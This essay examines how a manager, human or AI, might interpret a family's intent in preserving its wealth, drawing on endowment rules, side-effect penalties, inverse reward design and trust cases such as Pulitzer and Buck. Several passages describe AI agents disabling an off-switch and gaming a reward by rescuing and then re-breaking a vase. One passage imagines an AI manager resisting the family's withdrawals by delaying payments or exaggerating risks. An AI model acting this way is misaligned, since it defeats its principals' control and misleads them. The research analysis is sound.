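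The drafters were not worried that charities would now drain their endowments. They pointed out that charities had been spending less than the old floor allowed and had little reason to spend as much as they could. That argument is weaker for a manager who gains from overspending, and in that case a crude floor might still be better than none.

### Tobin's rule for spending

The economist James Tobin described preserving an endowment in terms of how much it can spend. He wrote in 1974 that its trustees are "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". In the rest of the passage, quoted in *Sustainable Spending and Portfolio Choice* (Campbell, 2022), he says that the trustees of a university like his own assume it to be immortal, and so want to know how much they can spend each year indefinitely. Spending at that rate lets the existing endowment keep supporting its current activities.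 *Shortfall Aversion* (Guasoni, Huberman and Ren, 2015) notes that Tobin's trustees also have no preference for the present over the future, so a scholarship in a hundred years counts for as much as one today.

The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. In *The impact of inflation on endowment assets*, Birkeland, Carr and Lavin applied it to the University of South Dakota's foundation, which had about $162 million in 2012. The foundation paid out 4.8% a year, charged a 2% administrative fee, and expected to earn 6.85%. That return would cover the payout and fee with 0.05% to spare, but it was nominal, so the fund would lose purchasing power whenever inflation exceeded 0.05%. Without new gifts, the balance would hardly change in 25 years, while its purchasing power would fall by about half. With costs rising at 2.95% a year, the foundation would need about $4.9 million of new gifts every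 year to maintain its purchasing power.

The result also depends on which price index the trustees use. Birkeland and colleagues give expected inflation of 2.39% for consumer prices and 3.47% for an index of universities' costs. The higher index is not obviously the right one, because universities sometimes use it to set salaries, which are then counted in the index. A family that mainly wants to pay for medical care and education would also have to choose between consumer prices and an index of its own costs.

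A rule about spending also affects how much risk a manager takes. Campbell and Sigalov (2020), in *Portfolio Choice with Sustainable Spending*, model trustees who must spend exactly the expected return each year. Let *w* be the fund, *r* the safe return after inflation, α the share of the fund in risky assets and μ the extra return those assets are expected to earn. Spending is then

*w* × ( *r* + αμ )

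When *r* falls, the trustees would like to soften the cut in today's spending, but they aren't allowed to draw on the capital, so they can only do this by raising α. Suppose that shares have a volatility of 18% and earn six percentage points more than safe assets, and that the trustees have a risk aversion of 3 and, unlike Tobin's, discount the future at 5% a year. In the model, they hold 40% in shares when safe assets earn 3%, and 51% when safe assets earn nothing. Without the spending rule, they would hold 62% in both cases, so the rule makes them more cautious but also leads them to add risk when the safe return falls to zero.

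Campbell and Sigalov also warn that the term "expected return" can mislead trustees. If trustees spend the simple average return, the fund's average future value equals its present value, but that average combines a few very large outcomes with many in which the fund has shrunk. With a volatility of 15%, the typical fund loses about 1.1% of its value a year and has 57% of its purchasing power left after 50 years. Given enough time, the fund almost certainly shrinks towards nothing. Trustees can avoid this by spending only the expected compound return, which is about 1.1 percentage points lower at that volatility.

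Governments use such rules too. Norway limits average spending from its oil fund to the expected real return, which it estimated at 4% until the spring of 2017 and at 3% after that. Whether a given level of spending preserves the fund therefore depends on a forecast, and a manager who wants to spend more can make a more optimistic one.

Some people who work with endowments reject the rule itself. Richard Jenkins wrote in Alliance magazine (2013) that preservation is "only ever a probability and never a certainty". He and his co-author Kate Rogers had calculated that a fund spending about 4% a year might have only an even chance of keeping its value over 30 years. He wanted trustees to think of themselves as stewards of a mission instead of guardians of money. His example was the Barrow Cadbury Trust, a British foundation with about £80 million that was spending 5.5% to 6% a year and accepted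 that its money might eventually run out.

The strongest case against the rule is that it can lead trustees to preserve the fund rather than the work the fund exists to support. In *University endowments*, Gilbert and Hrdlicka (2017) treat a university's research and teaching as investments, like the shares in its endowment. In their model, a university with many good projects spends heavily on them and keeps a small, safe endowment. A limit such as the 7% rule prevents that spending, so the university builds up a large endowment of risky assets instead. In *Endowment Spending Policy*, Mehrling also questions whether fairness between generations requires endowments to keep growing.

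Tobin's rule suits a university better than it suits this family, whose members have limited lifespans. The money is meant to support them while they are alive, so a manager who refuses to spend any capital when one of them is ill has misunderstood its purpose.

### Penalties for closing off options

The last and broadest meaning of preservation is keeping the family's options open, because whatever the family turns out to want, it will probably be better off if it can still choose. AI researchers have tried to build this idea into an agent's objective without listing everything the agent should leave alone.

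Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it makes other situations harder to reach. The penalty is a constant β multiplied by

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max( *R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0 )

Here *s* is the situation the agent has brought about, *s*′ is the baseline it is compared with, and the sum runs over all *N* possible situations *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already at *x*, lower if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if *x* cannot be reached.

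Suppose the family's fund has ten possible uses next year, all of them available if the manager does nothing. Putting half the money into an investment the fund can't sell for ten years rules out three of them, so *d* is 0.3. If β is $1 million, the manager should make the investment only if he expects it to earn at least $300,000 more than the alternative. He doesn't need to know which of the ten uses the family will want.

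Krakovna and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. In one world, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting situation, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. A manager told to keep the fund as he found it has the same reason to stop the family from spending it.

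A different fault arose from comparing the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had never acted. In a second world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt and break. Some versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A manager who did the same would earn a large profit, collect his bonus and then throw the profit away.

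The best baseline was the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the penalty avoided both faults. It also passed a third test, in which the agent had to push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, failed the box test with every baseline because it penalized all irreversible acts equally, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred.

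A related method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the list of situations with a set of other goals. It measures how well the agent could pursue each of those goals after an action, compared with doing nothing, and penalizes any difference. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that an agent which keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often keep its ability to pursue the right one, even though nobody has specified it. The designer can then correct the objective before the agent does something that makes correction useless. The other goals don't have to resemble what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, reports that randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent cautious and still effective in gridworlds.

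Neither method is close to ready for managing a fund. Computing *R* for every pair of situations is impractical outside a gridworld. The manager also ignores the penalty if β is too low and does nothing at all if it is too high. Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each test, by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on what the designers really wanted. A family that could score its manager that accurately would need the penalty much less.

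Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel means a crash. If the agent's actions are compared with that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. For a fund, doing nothing might mean keeping the present shares while one of the companies collapses, or holding cash while inflation reduces its value.

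*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists similar weaknesses in attainable utility preservation. The method requires knowing the best achievable result for every other goal, and it offers no principled way to set the strength of the penalty and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. The paper proposes having several weaker overseers score how far each action departs from a cautious default, then strengthening the penalty after bad outcomes and relaxing it after good ones. This solves much of the problem of choosing β, but only for bad outcomes that somebody notices, so it would not help if a diamond were missing but still appeared on camera.

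### Whose options the manager preserves

These penalties protect the agent's ability to reach situations or pursue goals, but the family wants to protect its own ability to do so. Protecting one often protects the other, since money the agent has lost is no use to either of them, but the two aims conflict when the family wants to take back control.

Krakovna and colleagues found a small example of this. In another gridworld, the agent could disable a switch that would otherwise turn it off before it reached its goal. When the penalty compared the agent's options with those it would have had if it had never acted, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch. Agents penalized for gaining options as well left it alone. However, penalizing gains also discourages the agent from making improvements that people want, such as earning a profit for a family whose assets it manages.

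Counting options without distinguishing between them also causes trouble. Krakovna and colleagues considered measuring an agent's overall control over its surroundings, but noticed that this measure might not change if the agent destroyed the sushi and replaced it with a vase, since it would lose one option and gain another. A manager who sells the family home and buys an equally valuable office building makes a similar exchange.

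In his 2019 essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines AI systems that gain "flexible influence" for people, meaning resources and influence that people can decide later how to use. He thinks these systems can do a great deal of good before people know what they want in the long run. The assumption is that whatever strategy an AI system with other aims could use to gain influence, people's own systems could use a similar one, so people would keep their share. Christiano discusses several ways this could fail. For example, people have to stay alive and safe, while an AI system with other aims may not need them to.

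For the family, this would mean a manager who preserves the fund's value, keeps enough of it in a form they can use, explains what they could do with the money, and hands it over when they ask. This describes security much better than a target of $20 million in ten years does, and it doesn't require predicting what the family will need in year four.

Even so, flexible influence is hard to measure, and the easiest proxy for it is money. A manager judged on that proxy would again be trying to increase a balance without limit. Some influence is also relative, so if every family has an AI agent gathering influence for later, one family's gain may be another's loss, as when families bid for the same land.

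A manager whose goal is to preserve the fund is also a danger to the family, because the family's constant withdrawals are one of the main threats to that goal. An AI agent could protect the balance by delaying payments, exaggerating the risks of a withdrawal or moving money into accounts that are slow to close. A manager may occasionally be right to question an instruction that would ruin the family, but one whose only goal is preservation has a reason to resist all spending.

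## Stating the principal's intent and inferring the rest

If the family tells its manager that the money is there to keep its members secure, he can use that purpose to judge whether a reason for spending it is good. He still has to work out what security requires when markets fall or someone gets ill, and his answer depends on what he thinks the family intends.

### Four senses of intent

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. A manager acting in good faith might interpret the family's wishes as any of four of these: its words, the purpose behind them, what it would want if rational and informed, or its interests.

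Suppose the family's written instruction is still to reach $20 million, and the fund holds $14 million two years before the deadline. $5 million of that is in shares of the company the grandfather founded. The family thinks these shares are its safest investment, but nobody in the family has read the company's published accounts, which show that the company can barely pay its debts. The family has also always refused to buy medical insurance, and would refuse even if it knew exactly what a serious illness costs.

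| What the manager follows | What he does |
|---|---|
| The words | Stakes the whole fund on a bet with a 70% chance of reaching $20 million |
| The purpose | Refuses the bet and moves most of the fund into safer assets, but keeps the company's shares |
| What the family would want if informed | Sells the company's shares as well |
| The family's interests | Also buys medical insurance |

Hardly anyone defends the first reading. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI agents should not follow instructions extremely literally. The second reading avoids the bet but does not protect the family from its own mistake about the shares.

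A manager who adopts the third reading acts on what the family would say if it had read the accounts. He can usually show it the accounts, so he has to guess only when there is no time to explain or the family cannot follow the explanation. But the family could still want something harmful after reading the accounts. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed, reason well and still pursue an end that harms himself or others.

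The fourth reading relies on what most people accept as good for a person, such as health, security and education. But a manager who buys the insurance overrules the family on a matter the family understands. Gabriel suggests using interests as a rough boundary that AI should not cross, which requires less than promoting them at every opportunity. On that view, the manager should recommend the insurance and leave the decision to the family.

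Gabriel's other two candidates are revealed preferences and values. A manager who goes by revealed preferences watches what the family does rather than what it says. However, many goals can explain the same behaviour. A family that keeps $1 million in cash may be afraid of illness, or may have forgotten about the account. Behaviour is also least informative about emergencies, because people rarely face them. If nobody has been seriously ill since the fund began, nothing the family has done shows how much cash it would want during a serious illness. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that developers nevertheless rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, although a consensus is emerging that this is not enough.

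A goal based on values also covers people outside the family, such as the tenants whose heating the manager stopped repairing. Gabriel favours principles that let the principal direct the agent within limits that protect others.

For most decisions, the purpose seems the best guide, provided the manager tells the family anything relevant they don't know. This keeps the family in charge, and the manager relies less on guesses about what they would want if they knew more.

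### Why a purpose is hard to put into words

People leave parts of their intentions undecided. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes intentions as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. When the family wrote "security", it had not decided whether that covered a cousin's debts, so the manager would not find an answer even if he read every letter the family had ever sent him.

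People also discover some of their preferences only when they have to choose. Korinek and Balwit write that human goals are often amorphous and easier to understand intuitively than to express, and that people weigh many aims against each other automatically, often without being aware of it. The family might sincerely say that it could live with a 30% fall, then find that it wants to sell everything when the fund drops from $10 million to $7 million.

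With several principals, there may be no single intent to state. Suppose a mother puts safety first, then growth, then spending more now. Her son's order is growth, spending, safety, and her daughter's is spending, safety, growth. Two of the three prefer safety to growth, two prefer growth to spending, and two prefer spending to safety. Whichever goal the manager puts first, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem with voting in 1785.

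Finally, the client's purpose can get lost between the client and the portfolio. A client talks to an adviser, the adviser ticks boxes on a form, the firm converts the form into a risk category, and someone else chooses investments for that category. Each may do the job honestly and still pass on less information about the purpose than they received.

### What shapes a client's portfolio

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) measured how far the portfolios of advised clients reflect the clients themselves. Four large Canadian financial institutions supplied records on more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients, including each client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge. The study compared how much of the variation in portfolios these traits explained with how much the adviser's identity explained.

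| | Share of portfolio held in equities | Share of risky assets held in Canadian equity funds |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by client traits | 12% | 4% |
| Variation explained by traits and adviser together | 30% | 28% |

The adviser's identity alone explained 22% of the variation in the share held in equities. Advisers took some account of their clients' risk tolerance and age. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% in risky assets on average and the most risk-tolerant held 80%, while older clients held somewhat less than younger ones. But moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th raised the share by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients.

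Foerster and colleagues tested whether cautious clients look for cautious advisers by studying clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. The clients had not chosen to switch, so a change in their own wishes is unlikely to explain the shift.

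The differences seem to have come from the advisers' own investment preferences. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), an earlier draft of the study, includes data on the personal portfolios of more than half the advisers. An adviser's own appetite for risk and for Canadian shares was by far the strongest predictor of what their clients held, even after allowing for the clients' traits.

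This isn't necessarily disloyal. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016) found that most advisers invest their own money just as they advise their clients to. They trade often, chase past returns and prefer expensive, actively managed funds to cheap index funds. Such an adviser sincerely recommends what he believes in, but his advice depends little on the client's purpose.

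Client traits explained little of the variation in portfolios, but this doesn't prove that clients had the wrong ones. A form may record risk tolerance badly, and 70% of the variation in the equity share remained unexplained even with the adviser included. Advisers would also have little reason to tailor portfolios if the right one were much the same for everyone, but then similar clients with different advisers should have held similar portfolios, and often they did not.

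Clients paid about 2.5% of their assets a year for these portfolios, 1.5 percentage points more than for life-cycle funds, which shift from shares to safer assets as retirement approaches. Advisers may earn some of that by helping clients save, reduce their taxes or worry less, but it is a high price for tailoring a portfolio to the client's purpose. An AI agent could read everything the family has written, but it could also apply one developer's default assumptions to every client, in place of the habits of 10,000 advisers.

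### When owners want more than market value

Even a principal whose money is invested in businesses may want something other than more money. In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a company's executives should follow the owners' desires, which would generally be to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) accepts that executives should serve the owners but denies that this usually means maximizing market value. Hart and Zingales ask why a person who would spend $100 of her own money to reduce pollution by $120 wouldn't want her company to do the same.

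Friedman's followers can answer that the company should make the money and let the shareholder spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when the good cause is separate from the business, because a shareholder can give a dollar to charity as effectively as the company can. But some harms cost more to undo than to prevent. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who care about the killings may achieve more by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to gun control.

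In their model, a shareholder votes for the cleaner of two policies if

π_clean > π_dirty − λ*d*

Here π is the company's profit under each policy, and *d* is the damage the dirty policy does to other people, measured in money. λ is how much the shareholder cares about that damage, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she minds it as much as her own losses.

The family's block of flats fits this model. The manager added $2 million to the fund by no longer repairing the heating. If the cold does the tenants $3 million of harm, a family member wants the repairs when 3λ is more than 2, or when λ is above two thirds. The $2 million gain would not cover compensation for the tenants, which would cost $3 million. If the harm were only $2 million, the family could compensate the tenants out of the gain, and even a member with a λ of 1 would have no reason to prefer the repairs.

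Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel responsible only for what they decide, so the same person may buy shares in a polluting company at full price and then vote for it to stop polluting. A manager who inferred her wishes from her purchases would conclude that she didn't care about pollution. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies and asset managers to ask investors what they want, for example by holding votes. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), notes that shareholders have begun to push companies to take actions that may lower the companies' market value.

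The economist Eugene Fama disagrees. In *Contract costs, stakeholder capitalism, and ESG* (2021), he argues that investors judge their welfare by everything they own and consume, which no single company can see. On the blog ProMarket, he adds that welfare, unlike wealth, has many dimensions. Shareholders who all want less pollution will still disagree about how much profit to give up for it, and a vote leaves the losers with a policy they dislike. Fama thinks the costs of writing and enforcing contracts around such disagreements usually make maximizing wealth the better rule.

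Another ProMarket article warns that managers could pursue their own pet causes and call it shareholder welfare, and that a 51% majority could spend the other 49%'s money on a cause the minority opposes. The article proposes letting a company pursue other aims if it declares them when it first sells shares, and requiring a vote for any it adds later. *Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* argues that the best incentives direct managers to the share price, because managers know a good deal about what raises it and very little about shareholders' social views. This argument resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's about tasks that nobody can measure, but it leads to the opposite advice.

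These replies are strong for a company with a million shareholders who have never met, but much weaker for a family of five, because the manager can ask all of them about the heating in one afternoon. The family can then write the answer into the mandate, or, if they disagree, the manager at least learns that they do.

### Treating an instruction as evidence

The manager can't ask about everything, so he also has to interpret what the family has already told him. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI agent should treat its written objective as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as a definition of it. The evidence is strongest for situations like those the designer had in mind when she wrote the objective.

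They compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" infers that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would normally have said so. Listeners interpret a sentence by considering what else the speaker could have said.

Let *w* be a possible true goal, *w̃* the instruction the principal gave and *M̃* the situation she was thinking of. Then

P( *w* | *w̃*, *M̃* ) ∝ P(*w*) × exp( β*V* ) / *Z*(*w*)

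The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(*w*) is how probable the goal *w* seemed before the instruction. *V* is how well following the instruction in situation *M̃* would satisfy *w*. β reflects how good the principal is at choosing instructions. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp( β*V* ) over all the instructions she could have given. A goal becomes more probable if the instruction would have served it well compared with the alternatives.

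Suppose the family wants either growth or security, and the manager considers the two equally likely at first. The family could have told him to "grow the fund" or to "hold bonds". It was thinking of ordinary investments, where growing the fund means buying a broad mix of shares. Such a mix suits a growth-minded family best, but over ten years it also serves security slightly better than bonds do, because inflation erodes bonds. Let the values of *V* be as follows, with β equal to 1:

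| True goal | "Grow the fund" | "Hold bonds" |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 2 | 1 |

A family that wants growth says "grow the fund" with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. A family that wants security says it with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. After the manager hears the instruction, the probability that the family wants growth is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.73), or about 55%. He has learned very little from the instruction, because both families would probably have given it.

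The manager then comes across the all-or-nothing bet, which the family had never thought about. Suppose that, compared with bonds, the bet is equivalent to a $3 million gain for a family that wants growth and an $8 million loss for a family that wants security. On average it is worth 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 8, or about −$2 million, so he should refuse it, though he would have accepted it if he had taken the instruction literally.

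The answer changes if the family knew about such bets when it wrote the instruction. Following the instruction would then have meant taking the bet, which might score −6 for security. A family that wanted security would have said "grow the fund" less than one time in a thousand, so the manager could be almost certain that the family wanted growth. The same words can justify opposite decisions, depending on whether the family had such bets in mind.

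Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot travels to a target. The designer's map contained only dirt and grass besides the target, so her objective didn't cover lava. About 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. Robots that followed the written objective often drove through lava. Other robots treated the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. It wasn't reliable evidence about lava, because any score for lava would have led to the same behaviour on her map. These robots therefore chose the route that looked best under the worst plausible goal, and they usually avoided the lava. The method also worked when the robot had no label for lava and used only raw sensor readings. It worked less well when the robot first had to classify each square as one of the terrains it knew.

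The method needs a lot of information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes knowledge of the instruction, the other instructions the designer could have chosen, and how an agent would behave under each. The agent also needs a set of possible goals with a starting probability for each. If none of these is close to the true goal, inference will not find it. For example, a manager who considers only growth and security will never discover that the family cares about its tenants.

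Computing the answer also takes a lot of computation, since *Z*(*w*) requires working out what a manager would do under every alternative instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simple goals made of weighted features and assumed that designers' mistakes are independent, but real families make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting inflation every time they name a figure. The experiments involved no human designers, so they don't show how well the formula describes how people choose instructions.

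Planning for the worst plausible goal also makes an agent avoid anything unfamiliar, including good things. A robot that avoids unexpected lava will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. What the agent chooses depends on what it compares its options with. If the manager scores everything relative to bonds, he will leave bonds only for something that is better under every plausible goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing options with the average outcome on the designer's own map, but they expect the right comparison to vary. Krakovna and colleagues' penalties for closing off options had a similar weakness because their results also depended on the baseline.

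### When the manager should ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell had described a more general setting, now often called an assistance game. A person and a machine both try to achieve the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about the goal from what the person does, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the machine. Asking questions and accepting corrections are part of doing the job well, because the machine has no other goal to protect.

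In the earlier example, if the manager doesn't ask the family what it wants, he refuses the bet and the family gets the value of bonds. If he asks and the family answers correctly, he takes the bet only when the family wants growth. There is a 55% chance that it does, and the bet then adds $3 million, so asking is worth about $1.6 million. He should ask unless the delay would cost more than that.

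A wrong answer reduces the benefit, because it can lead him to bet the savings of a family that wants security. If one answer in five is wrong, the question is worth only about $0.6 million. If more than about 31% are wrong, he does better to ignore the answer and keep the bonds. He is more likely to get a correct answer by asking "Would you accept a 30% chance of losing everything?", which describes the family's actual choice, than by asking "Are you comfortable with risk?", which they may agree to carelessly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* builds on the same idea. Its agent asks the designer to compare several possible objectives, selected for how much her choice would reveal.

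A question has no value if the answer wouldn't change the manager's decision. If two funds serve growth and security equally well, for example, he can pick either without knowing which goal the family prefers. He should save his questions for decisions where the plausible goals call for different actions and a mistake would be costly. Gabriel adds that an AI agent may work too fast for people to direct it continuously, so it needs sensible defaults for when nobody answers.

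Human agents already work under a legal version of this arrangement. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that in American law an agent has implied authority to do what he reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. Suppose a principal asks him to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. The postal service would charge $75 and a private courier $95. If the post has recently been unreliable, he may reasonably choose the courier. But if he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

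Software has no money of its own to lose, and what an instruction implies can change with circumstances. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. An order for eggs normally implies a reasonable price. But during an outbreak of bird flu, the agent has to weigh a high price against going without a staple food. It can't tell from the shopping list which the customer would prefer, but it can find out with a quick question.

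### Signed statements of intent for AI payments

Payment companies and shops need evidence that a customer has authorized an AI agent to buy something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides this evidence as digitally signed records. A customer who is present for the purchase signs a record of the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs an intent mandate in advance.

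In the first version of the protocol, the data format for an intent mandate had six main fields:

- a description of what the customer wants, which the agent writes in ordinary language and she confirms
- whether she must approve the final basket
- the sellers the agent may use, if she wants to restrict them
- the specific products it may buy, if she wants to restrict those
- whether it must be possible to return the purchase for a refund
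- the time at which the mandate expires

A computer can check whether a seller is on the list or the mandate has expired, but it can't check the description in the same way. Suppose the family's agent has a mandate to buy "a replacement pump for the heating in the flats" by Friday from one of two suppliers. If neither has the right pump, the agent can't tell from the structured fields whether a slightly weaker pump today is better than the right one next week, or that the family would gladly pay for electric heaters in the meantime. The family could put its reason into the description: "The tenants have no heating, and we want them warm as soon as possible." An agent that understands this could suggest the heaters, but it would have to ask before buying them because the mandate covers only a pump.

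The agent has to describe the request in its own words, which gives the family a chance to correct the agent before any money moves. This works only if someone reads the description. A customer who confirms twenty a day will probably stop reading them, and her signature will then show only that she agreed to the words, not that they match her purpose.

The format also doesn't record what else the money is for. An agent can buy the right pump from the right supplier with cash that the family needs for a hospital bill the same week. Spending caps limit the damage, but they don't specify which bill to pay first. Signing a bad instruction doesn't improve it either. If the family signed a mandate to turn $10 million into $20 million, the record would show exactly what the family had authorized, but the manager would still have to work out why they wanted the money.

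## When preservation and the stated intent conflict

A manager cannot ask a dead principal what he meant. Joseph Pulitzer died in 1911 and left his shares in two newspaper companies in trust for his family. He let the trustees sell the shares in the St. Louis company whenever they thought best, but forbade them to sell the shares in the company that published the New York *World*. By 1931 the *World* was running out of money, and the trustees, Pulitzer's three sons, asked a New York court to let them sell.

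### What Pulitzer wrote and what the court decided

Foley's opinion deciding the case, *In re the Estate of Pulitzer*, quotes the clause in full. The trustees had no power to sell the New York shares under "any circumstances whatever". Pulitzer also charged his sons and descendants with "preserving, perfecting and perpetuating" the *World*, for which he said he had sacrificed his health. He wanted them to run it as a public institution and "from motives higher than mere gain", as he had.

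The company's three New York papers had lost an average of about $812,000 a year from 1926 to 1930. In 1930 they lost almost $2 million, even though the company had cut its costs by $1.25 million, and it expected to lose $2.5 million in 1931. Its reserves would keep the papers going for three more months at most.

The trustees' lawyers gave Foley a narrow argument for allowing the sale. They said Pulitzer had forbidden the sale of shares, but here the company was selling its newspapers. They also read the passage about preserving the *World* as advice to his sons personally, not an order to them as trustees. Foley found some support for this but preferred a broader reason. He held that in an emergency a court can save a trust's beneficiaries from losing a large asset, even if the will expressly forbids the sale. He reasoned that Pulitzer's "dominant purpose" must have been to give his children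 a fair income and his grandchildren an undiminished fund, and that a man so good at business could not have wanted the papers to continue out of "mere vanity" until nothing was left. An appeal court affirmed the result without giving reasons in *In re the Judicial Settlement of the Account of Proceedings of Pulitzer* (1932).

A strict reader would object that Foley replaced Pulitzer's stated purpose with a more ordinary one. Pulitzer had ranked the paper's public role above profit. He knew how to grant a power of sale, because he granted one over the St. Louis shares in the same clause. Heavy losses are the most obvious reason to sell a newspaper, so it is hard to believe that he meant to exclude them from "any circumstances whatever".

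This objection is stronger against Foley's account of what Pulitzer wanted than against the sale itself. The trustees had three months' money left, so they could not have preserved the *World* for long by obeying Pulitzer. But a judge who took the paper's survival as the purpose might have cared who bought it. The Fort Worth Press (1931) reported a plan to combine the papers with the buyer's. A group of veteran employees had made a rival offer. Foley refused to compare the bids because his court had no power over the company's contracts, and he left the choice to the company's directors.

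### Departure, cy-près and correction

American courts can now change a trust's terms in several ways. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law published in 2000, has a section on each of them. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia had enacted the code by 2009, according to *Burn the Rembrandt?*, an essay by Langbein, one of the code's drafters.

Section 412 covers departure from a trust's terms, which lawyers also call deviation. In the version the Illinois General Assembly enacted, a court may change the terms if the change would further the trust's purposes and something has happened that the settlor, the person who set up the trust, did not anticipate. In making the change, the court follows the settlor's probable intention as far as it can. The court may also change administrative terms, which govern how the trustee manages the property, if keeping them would be impracticable or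 wasteful, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Pulitzer's ban on selling would probably count as an administrative term.

Cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", applies only to charities. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) quotes the traditional test, which requires that the particular purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and that the settlor had a more general wish to give to charity. The court then redirects the money to another purpose within that general wish. For example, if a donor leaves money to treat a disease that doctors later eradicate, a court might redirect it to treating a similar disease. Section 413 of the code also allows a change when the original purpose has become wasteful.

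Section 415 allows a court to correct mistakes even if the wording is clear. Florida's version, which the law firm PTM Legal reproduces, requires clear and convincing evidence that a mistake of fact or law affected both the settlor's intent and the terms. The mistake can be in the wording, as when a typist leaves a zero off a sum, or in the settlor's reasons for choosing the terms.

Suppose the family's grandfather forbade his trustees to sell shares in the company he founded because he thought it had no debts. If the company was already insolvent when he signed, a court could correct his mistake. If it was sound then and failed ten years later, he made no mistake, and the trustees would need to rely on section 412.

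### Too much money for Marin County

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to care for the needy in Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. The estate was mostly shares in a small oil company. The tax authorities valued the shares at about $11.7 million, and Shell bought them in 1979 for about $253 million. Marin was then one of the richest counties in the United States.

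The San Francisco Foundation, a charity that served Marin and four neighbouring counties, was responsible for giving away the income. It gave a homeowners' association $20,000 to hire a swimming coach, a grant it now calls questionable. In January 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend part of the income in the other four counties. It argued that spending so much in such a rich place was impracticable and inefficient, though it did not claim to have met every need in Marin.

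John Simon, a professor at Yale, made the best argument for the change. Donors usually match the size of the area they serve to the size of the gift, and Mrs Buck had done so with the gift she thought she was making. Simon called the later increase a "posthumous surprise" and asked whether she would have wanted to be an exception to this practice once the gift had grown so large.

The surprise may have been smaller than he thought. Mrs Buck's lawyer said that she and her husband believed the shares were worth much more than their market price and had told him to hold on to them. Each of the five wills she made between 1961 and 1973 limited the money to Marin. The foundation knew about the sale to Shell when it accepted the trust. Its director wrote in January 1983 that good applications from Marin exceeded the available income and would do so for at least five more years.

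At the trial in 1986, the judge excluded evidence of greater needs in other counties. The foundation could still try to prove that its spending in Marin was inefficient, so in court its staff criticized the charities they had been funding. After nearly six months, the foundation withdrew its request and resigned. Some supporters of the change continued the case, and the judge ruled against them in August. He found that Mrs Buck had meant the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". Nobody appealed, so no higher court considered Simon's argument. The trust paid the lawyers' fees, which came to over $12 million, slightly more than the tax value of the original gift.

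Dale points out that the will allowed more uses of the money than either side's rhetoric suggested. The trustees had to spend it in Marin, but they did not have to spend it on Marin's residents. A research institute in the county could have served people anywhere.

### Too little money for the Barnes collection

Albert Barnes, a wealthy art collector, set up a foundation in 1922 to teach people about art. He endowed it with $6 million and filled its gallery in Lower Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, with works by painters such as Cézanne and Renoir. He required the paintings to stay exactly where they were when he died.

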